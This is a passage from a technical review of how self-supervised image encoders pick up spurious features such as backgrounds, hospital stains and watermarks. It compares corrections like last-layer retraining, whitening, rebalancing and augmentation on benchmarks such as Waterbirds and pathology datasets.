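where $c$ is the content and $s$ the style. If the two vectors have length 1 and lie 60 degrees apart, each is 30 degrees from $v$, so its content part has length 0.87 and its style part 0.5. The main experiments use two content directions instead of one. A decoder then rebuilds both versions of the picture from a masked copy's features and the matching style vector. Since the style arrives separately, the encoder's other features don't need to contain it. Training takes 40% more GPU time than MAE.

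Restyling an image changes its textures and colours but usually leaves a lake's outline in place. The lake then appears in both the original and restyled images, so HyGDL treats it as content.

Generative models can replace the lake in the background. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) isolates the object, generates new surroundings and trains the encoder to match the variants. This is similar to pasting random backgrounds behind the naturalist's birds. The paper mentions a structural causal model, but only to divide the image into causal and spurious features. The final fine-tuning stage needs labels for both class and background.

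*SAGE* (2026) uses class labels but no background labels. It clusters the images to find underrepresented kinds, generates more of them, and uses a balanced synthetic set to reweight the classifier's last layer. Its worst-group accuracy is 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. It scores higher than LateTVG on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it uses class labels to identify which distinctions matter, information that LateTVG's pretraining lacks. *$A^2$* (2026) also acts on the input, arguing that reweighting and retraining come too late because the spurious feature is already in the representation.

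### When the easy feature is the one you want

None of these methods needs a graph, but each works only if something is true about how features relate to the later label. The assumptions are easy to miss because they take the form of statements about networks or images:

| Method | What has to be true | Case where it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Lens, edited images alone | Features that a small edit can remove are not needed | A bird's beak, which is small |
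| Predictive contrastive learning | Important features affect many pixels | A small lesion on a scan |
| LateTVG | Pruning removes the spurious feature more than the wanted one | Fine plumage detail that depends on small weights |
| HyGDL | Texture and colour do not determine the label | Bird species that differ mainly in plumage |

The lens can remove useful features as well as shortcuts. When changes were penalized most heavily, it edited a dog's eyes and nose, and it reached the legs only when the penalty was lower. Changing a whole frame incurs about 500 times the penalty of changing a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by the same amount per pixel, so the lens is likely to erase a waterbird's beak long before it erases the lake. Minderer and colleagues therefore keep the features of the unedited image. Fu and colleagues similarly concede that texture can be very informative for fine-grained classification.

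Suppose that the naturalist's waterbirds are all white and the landbirds all brown, and that the camera used on the coast leaves a faint mark on each photograph. Plumage colour belongs to the bird and is easier to learn than the mark, which reveals only the site. A method that treats the easiest feature as the unwanted one will therefore discourage colour and may push the encoder toward the mark. Colour always identifies the type of bird correctly, whereas the mark does so in 90% of the naturalist's photographs, and in only half of those taken after someone releases the birds at sites chosen by coin toss. Li, Liu and Ren (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, make a similar criticism of supervised methods that identify spurious features by their simplicity.

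Methods that try to keep every feature, such as predictive contrastive learning and multistage training, can be used without knowing whether the bird or the background is the shortcut. The same encoder could also be used to classify habitats. But the classifier must then learn which feature to use from its labelled data, which may be just as biased.

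## How the corrections fare on out-of-distribution data

Out-of-distribution data can differ from the training data in several ways, and not all of them test whether an encoder still uses a shortcut. The most direct test changes a known correlation. For example, the test images may contain the same kinds of birds and backgrounds as the training images, but with more of the waterbirds on land. Other tests introduce a new style, such as drawings for an encoder trained on photographs. Others introduce new classes or a new task, and provide labelled examples for training a classifier.

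### What each causal method has faced

The main tests of the causal methods fall under these headings as follows:

| Method | A known correlation changes | New style | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLIC and ReLICv2 | ObjectNet, in part | ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | |
| ICL-MSR | COCO bounding boxes, in part | | |
| Matched batches | Waterbirds, Colored MNIST | PACS, OfficeHome | |
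| Averaging over patches | ImageNet-9, Waterbirds | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | |
| Adjustment for BERT's word features | Names of review sites | | |
| Interventional few-shot learning | | | Bird species |

Of the three methods that change self-supervised pretraining itself, only matched batches was tested on data where the shortcut suggests the wrong answer. Its accuracy on the worst group of that dataset, Waterbirds, stayed well below chance. The other tests used ObjectNet, which changes the object's angle as well as its setting, and images cropped to a bounding box. Cropping removes most of the background but doesn't make it misleading.

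A gain on a new task is weak evidence that an encoder has dropped a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work on the new task. Suppose a classifier for the naturalist's photographs uses only the background, which matches the bird 82% of the time, and the encoder identifies the background correctly 80% of the time. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 ≈ 69%. If a better encoder identifies every background, accuracy rises to 82%, but for birds outside their usual habitat it falls from 20% to zero. The transfer test would show a 13-point gain, all of it from identifying the background more accurately.

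Another weakness of the few-shot gains, as in interventional few-shot learning, is that averaging several predictors may have raised accuracy just by reducing random error.

### The encoder's fault or the classifier's

A low score on the worst group can mean that the encoder never learned the bird, or that it did and the classifier ignored it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated the two possibilities for supervised networks. They trained each network on biased data in the ordinary way, discarded its last layer, and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers from every group. The rest of the network stayed frozen. Accuracies in per cent were:

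| Dataset | Worst group, old layer | Worst group, new layer | Average, old layer | Average, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The last two datasets consist of text. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" correlate with contradiction between two sentences, and in CivilComments, mentions of religions and other identities correlate with toxicity. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss and requires a group label for every training example. It reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Retraining one layer did about as well and required group labels only for the validation set.

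The features had evidently encoded the birds all along. One network, trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and the pattern held without exception, scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images but 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues put the birds on a plain grey background. These networks started from ImageNet weights, which may already have encoded birds well. In smaller experiments without pretraining, the wanted feature could still be decoded in most cases. The exception was a case in which the shortcut, a simple digit, was perfectly correlated with the wanted feature, a photograph of a car or truck, and was much easier to learn.

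Supervised training encourages a network to learn any feature that predicts the label, including the bird's features. Contrastive training doesn't encourage this once other features are enough to identify the image, so retraining the last layer works only if the encoder has kept the bird's features. It could not have helped the SimCLR encoder that recognised CIFAR-10 objects at chance level when they appeared beside a digit. Hamidieh and colleagues also trained their final classifiers on balanced labels, and SimSiam still scored only 48.3% on the worst group of Waterbirds, so most of that failure comes from the encoder.

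In the ImageNet experiments, retraining the last layer on photographs with shuffled backgrounds clearly reduced the network's reliance on backgrounds, but only slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, a test of new styles. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the renditions in ImageNet-R differ from photographs mainly in ways other than background. ReLIC's results on ImageNet-R are therefore weak evidence for or against its reliance on backgrounds.

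### Background features in DINOv2

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, applied the same kind of diagnosis to a large self-supervised encoder. They trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of three networks, first on the biased Waterbirds training set, and then on part of the test set with equal numbers of water and land backgrounds. They tested the second classifier on the remaining images. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

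| Encoder | Trained on biased data | Trained on balanced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 60.2 | 82.9 |
| RegNetY, fine-tuned with labels | 83.5 | 94.1 |
| DINOv2, self-supervised | 88.5 | 94.6 |

The gap between the columns, which is roughly how much a better classifier could recover, is 23 points for ResNet-50 and 6 for DINOv2. The networks differ in size, architecture and training data, so DINOv2's lead may be unrelated to the absence of labels. Still, the result shows that self-supervised pretraining without a causal correction can produce an encoder that preserves information about the bird in a form a classifier can easily use.

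Removing the background from DINOv2's features is harder than identifying the bird from them. Darbinyan and colleagues measured how much each feature dimension responded to pixels inside and outside the bird, then kept the dimensions that responded most to the bird. With 100 dimensions, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose to 67.7%, whereas DINOv2's fell to 79.8%. Keeping 700 of DINOv2's dimensions left its accuracy at 88.6%, no better than keeping them all. Individual dimensions apparently mix bird and background, so masking single channels, as ICL-MSR does, would do little to separate the two.

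A linear transformation separated bird from background much better. The researchers trained it to divide the features into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background, and a remainder. They used training data with groups of equal size and penalised dependence between the first two parts. A classifier on the main directions of the bird part reached 94.0% with DINOv2. The method needs a background label for every training image, and someone with those labels could balance the classifier's training data instead.

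### Why a linear probe prefers the background

The directions in which features vary most tend to encode the background. When Darbinyan and colleagues kept only the 20 directions of greatest variance in DINOv2's features, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.5% to 80.6%. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why this matters for the classifier. Among classifiers that separate the training data, the usual training procedure approaches the one with the smallest weights. Let $v_k$ be the classifier's reliance on direction $k$ after rescaling every direction to the same variance, and let $\lambda_k$ be the original variance. The quantity that training keeps small is

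$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

If the background direction has four times the variance of the bird direction, relying on it to the same degree adds only a quarter as much to the sum of squared weights. The probe therefore relies more on the background, even when both features separate the training data equally well.

Whitening removes this preference by centring the features, removing the correlations between them and giving every direction the same variance before probe training. It needs no labels or knowledge of the shortcut, and Holstege and colleagues report that it improves robustness on standard benchmarks. In their theoretical model, a core feature and a spurious one both have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the spurious attribute matches the label 90% of the time. When there are more noise features than examples, whitening leads to a weight of about 0.97 on the core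 feature and 0.02 on the spurious one, measured on a common scale.

The formula's result depends on how clearly the encoder represents the core feature. If that feature is much noisier, with a noise standard deviation of 1, extending the formula to unequal noise gives the spurious feature about twice the weight of the core one. Whitening corrects a bias toward large features, but a whitened probe will still rely on the background if the encoder represents the background reliably and the bird poorly.

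### Newer encoders and the hospital in the slide

DINOv3's own evaluation suggests the same conclusion as the results for DINOv2 but doesn't establish it. Siméoni and colleagues report that a linear probe on DINOv3's features identified species with 92.4% accuracy in CUB, the source of the birds in Waterbirds, so the features must contain a lot of information about the birds. But CUB's photographs have ordinary backgrounds in both the training and test sets, which makes this a transfer test. Only a test with misleading backgrounds could show how much the classifier relies on the background.

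A shortcut can come from pretraining alone. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a CLIP model classified Waterbirds images from text descriptions. Its accuracy was 75.3% on average and 47.2% on the worst group. The model never used the Waterbirds training set, so bias in that set cannot explain the gap. DIAL, a correction that needs no downstream labels, raised worst-group accuracy to 64.9%.

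Pathology offers a more practical test, because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten encoders for microscope images and found that all of them represented the hospital strongly. Classifiers could predict the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. Wrong diagnoses from the encoders were often caused by similarity to images of another class from the same hospital.

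Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, measured ten encoders with a robustness index that increases when images with similar features share biology rather than a hospital. Before fine-tuning, scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.89 and averaged 0.72. Phikon-v2 scored 0.47, no better than its predecessor Phikon at 0.48. Phikon-v2's features for lymph-node images fell into clusters that matched the hospital fairly well (0.46 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but matched the presence of cancer no better than chance (0.00).

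Fine-tuning raised the average index to 0.87, and Phikon-v2's clusters then matched cancer status (0.67) instead of the hospital (0.01). None of the five hospitals in that test had supplied images for the fine-tuning. Results on other tasks mostly improved too, so on these benchmarks the encoders could become less sensitive to the hospital without losing useful information. But the gains were uneven. On the same lymph-node images, the older Phikon's score rose only from 0.01 to 0.24. The work comes from Waiv, a company that distributes two of the fine-tuned encoders.

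In *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) edited 24 real videos and gave them to MMAudio, a pretrained network that generates sound for a video. MMAudio is not a self-supervised encoder, but the same test would work on one. Turning a video grey changed the main type of sound 62% of the time, and rotating its colours did so 54% of the time. Random pixel noise of the same strength as these edits changed the sound 60% and 65% of the time, so the network was sensitive to almost any disturbance, and the results are not evidence that it relied on colour in particular. Anyone who tests an encoder by replacing backgrounds needs a similar control.

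### Scale, variety and longer training

On Waterbirds, the choice of pretraining seems to matter far more than a causal correction. Matched batches raised SimCLR's worst-group accuracy from about 19% to 25%, and LateTVG, which uses no causal graph, raised SimSiam's from 48% to 56%. DINOv2 reached 88.5% with an ordinary classifier trained on biased labels. These comparisons are not controlled, because the encoders differ in size and the classifiers were trained differently. A fair test would train the same large encoder on the same data with and without a correction. Still, a designer with a small dataset would do better starting from a large pretrained encoder than applying either method to one trained from scratch.

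Model size explains only part of such differences. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pathology encoders with older convolutional networks under realistic disturbances. The pathology encoders were more robust, but medium-sized ones did at least as well as the largest. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, enlarging a network from 2,700 to 1.1 million parameters did not reduce its error under shift. Appearance and event matched perfectly in the training data, so a network of any size could not have learned from that data that appearance was the wrong feature.

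The same simulation shows how much depends on exceptions. In its artificial world there are eight events and eight appearances. The sound depends on the event and on its distance, but never on appearance, which is the easier of the two to read from the video. A network learns to predict the sound from the video and the distance. In a chosen share of the training examples, appearance matches the event, and in the rest it is random. At test it is always random. The mean squared errors at test were:

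| Share of examples in which appearance must match the event | 400 steps | 1,500 steps | 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.0010 |
| 95% | 0.0099 | 0.0028 | 0.0012 |
| 99% | 0.0519 | 0.0216 | 0.0015 |
| 100% | 0.1046 | 0.1131 | 0.1320 |

Longer training nearly removed the shortcut when as few as 1% of examples were random, but made it worse when none were. This fits the calculation for the XOR model, where the more complex rule emerges slowly when exceptions are rare. The number of exceptions matters as well as their share. Each step uses 256 examples, so with 1% random, a run of 6,000 steps includes about 13,400 mismatches. Waterbirds has 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, few enough for a large network to memorise, and longer training only repeats them.

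Contrastive pretraining resembles the bottom row of the table in one respect. Both views in a positive pair come from the same photograph, so they share a background unless an augmentation changes it. This is true however weakly birds and backgrounds correlate, and however long training runs. More data can help if it includes many photographs with similar backgrounds, because the background then no longer identifies an image and the encoder needs other features. That may be one reason why large, varied collections produce better encoders, although it would not apply to a collection in which every background is distinctive.

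When a shortcut correlates perfectly with the downstream label, a person has to supply the information needed to tell it apart from the wanted feature. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a training set with only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Renaming the two labels "water" and "land" would swap the wanted feature and the shortcut without changing the data. Their method takes the broader category, "bird", as an extra input and uses CLIP to locate the parts of the image that belong to it. This works if the shortcut lies outside the bird, but it would not help with a misleading feature of the bird itself.

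### Removing a confounder that everyone can see

In medical imaging, too, collecting more images does not guarantee the kind of variety that weakens shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) cites a COVID-19 collection in which almost all positive scans came from one source. Adding hospitals to such a collection can strengthen the link between hospital and diagnosis.

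Their benchmark, published in February 2026, asks how well several methods remove a confounder when every training image has a label for it. The encoders learned from labels, not through self-supervision. Each one produced four numbers, two for the main task and two for the confounder. In training, the two labels matched in 95% of images, and in the hardest test they matched in only 5%. The tasks and confounders were:

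- digits 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, confounded with the thickness of the writing
- fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, confounded with the patient's sex
- drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, confounded with an artificial image filter

The scores in the next table are AUROC, the probability in per cent that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 50 for guessing.

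| Training method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 |

Rebalancing here means repeating images from the rare groups. The adversarial method trains the encoder so that a second classifier cannot predict the confounder. The methods in the last three rows penalise statistical dependence between the two halves of the representation, each using a different measure.

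Simple rebalancing accounts for most of the improvement. Adding distance correlation raised the score by only one point on digits and X-rays, and on the X-rays that is within the variation between runs. The gain on eye scans was larger, at 8 points, but scores there varied by 9 points with rebalancing alone. The mutual-information method did well without rebalancing, but took 52 minutes to converge on the X-rays, compared with 2 for rebalancing.

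The training methods differed more in their representations than in their scores. On X-rays, a nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the patient's sex from the half of the representation meant for the disease with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing, and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. A classifier can therefore do well under distribution shift even if its features still contain the confounder.

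Rebalancing worked on this benchmark but did not consistently help when Hamidieh and colleagues used it in self-supervised pretraining. The difference in objectives may explain this. A supervised loss rewards a model for using the confounder, because the confounder predicts the label, and making the groups equal in size removes that reward. A contrastive loss doesn't use the label, so it has no such reward to remove. The benchmark therefore supports balancing the downstream classifier's training data more than the encoder's.

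### Interventions that cover only some of the shortcuts

Augmentations and generated backgrounds always leave some shortcuts untouched. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyzes how this affects a classifier. In the paper's model, a core feature and several shortcuts each predict the label independently. A feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ is weighted by its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. An edit "covers" a shortcut by making it random during training, which reduces its weight to zero. The trained classifier is correct when the remaining features that point to the right label have more total weight than those that point to the wrong one.

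Suppose the bird agrees with the label 90% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 92%. The weights are 2.20, 2.94 and 2.44. The totals for a test photograph with a clearly visible bird are then:

| Misleading features | Nothing covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark only | 2.70 | −0.24 | 2.20 |
| Background only | 1.70 | 4.64 | 2.20 |
| Both | −3.19 | −0.24 | 2.20 |

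Covering the background improves the worst total from −3.19 to −0.24. But photographs with a misleading watermark that were classified correctly are now misclassified, because the background had been offsetting the watermark's effect. Alavi proves that, in this model, covering another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups.

In tests on photographs with both a background and a watermark, covering only one of them also reduced accuracy on photographs where only the other was misleading. With neither covered, worst-group accuracy was 66.5%. Covering only the background raised it to 93.4%, but accuracy on photographs with only a misleading watermark fell by 3.8 points. Covering only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but accuracy on photographs with only a misleading background fell by 5.7 points. Covering both raised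 worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Worst-group accuracy alone does not show the losses from covering only one feature.

Those edits were exact because the photographs were composites. Generated edits raised worst-group accuracy only to 78.9% on the same data. Many left the background unchanged, and only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits in the tests changed the type of background. Edits that damage the bird are worse. With the background covered, replacing the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the edits, while keeping the label, lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. An augmentation such as a tight crop carries a similar risk if it removes the bird from one view.

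Partial coverage may help even less when each shortcut is sufficient by itself. Xu and colleagues trained a network with three such shortcuts. The error under shift was 0.160 with none of them randomised, 0.171 with one, 0.201 with two and 0.0001 with all three. When only one or two were randomised, the network switched to those that remained. When each shortcut matched the event only 80% of the time, randomising just one reduced the error from 0.0040 to 0.0005. Colour distortion in view matching could fail in the same way, because it leaves the water's ripples for the encoder to use.

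Alavi also provides evidence on whether to change the encoder or the classifier. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose encoder already represented the birds, training only the last layer on edited photographs gave 95.7% on the worst group, close to the 98.2% from training the whole network. In another experiment, a network was trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs on data with four shortcuts, and its encoder hardly represented the animals. Retraining only the last layer of this network gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network.

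### General doubts about causal and invariant prediction

Three critiques of causal and invariant prediction in supervised learning predate most of these tests. Some apply to self-supervised encoders more than others.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. They proved that in a linear model the method can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious features. Suppose two training hospitals leave the same two marks on their scans. For patients with pneumonia, the marks have average strengths of 3 and 1 at one hospital and 1 and 3 at the other. For healthy patients the signs are reversed, and the noise is the same everywhere. The sum of the marks averages 4 for patients with pneumonia and −4 for healthy patients at both hospitals, so it passes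 the test for invariance. At a new hospital where the strengths for pneumonia are −2 and −2, the sum points to the wrong diagnosis. A third training hospital with strengths of 3 and 3 would expose the problem, because no weighted sum of the marks, apart from zero, has the same average at all three.

Augmentations play a similar role to environments in methods such as ReLIC. A designer can produce as many as needed, but they may not vary enough. Colour shifts, for example, leave the shoreline in place however many are used. View matching provides the paired versions of each image that von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem relies on, but the theorem also requires augmentations that can change every style factor.

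Xu and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation with two environments, and its error under shift was 0.082, compared with 0.081 for ordinary training. This supports the critique less than it seems to, because ordinary training had the same error on familiar data, so there was no sign of a shortcut for the method to remove. Xu and colleagues' own method, which randomises appearance, had an error of 0.001 on both kinds of data, which suggests that the other networks had fitted the task poorly.

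Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed and gave every method on it the same opportunity for tuning. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. Darbinyan and colleagues (2023) wrote that, to their knowledge, no method for learning representations without spurious features consistently beat ordinary training.

Some reported gains from causal methods may come from trying many settings and reporting the best result. If random variation between settings has a standard deviation of one point, reporting the best of 20 settings will add about 1.9 points on average, even if the method does nothing. Many of the gains from causal methods are of that size. The risk is greatest when researchers choose settings on the shifted test data, as Mao and colleagues did for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

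Defenders of causal methods can reply that most of DomainBed's datasets test new styles, whereas the theory concerns changes in a correlation. Wang and colleagues' balancing method gained most on Colored MNIST, where the correlation reverses, and little elsewhere. The reply is fair if users know that a correlation may reverse, but it also gives them little reason to expect much from the method on new styles such as sketches.

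Nastl and Hardt (2024) question whether causal features transfer better. They compared predictors on 16 tasks with tabular data, in areas such as health, employment and education. Predictors that used every available feature were more accurate than those restricted to likely causes of the outcome, in both familiar and new domains. One reply is that the researchers had to judge which recorded features were causes, and that important causes may be missing from the tables. Another is that a worst-case guarantee does not imply better results under the moderate shifts that usually occur.

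The comparison between causes and other features does not apply directly to images. A bird's species affects its pixels, not the reverse, so a classifier restricted to causes of the label would have no pixels to use. But discarding a predictive feature can still lower accuracy on images. In the earlier example, a view always shows the background but identifies the bird only 80% of the time. If bird and background match in 90% of the training photographs and 85% of those from a new place, predicting from the background is still more accurate there. Ignoring the background improves accuracy only where the match rate is below 80%.
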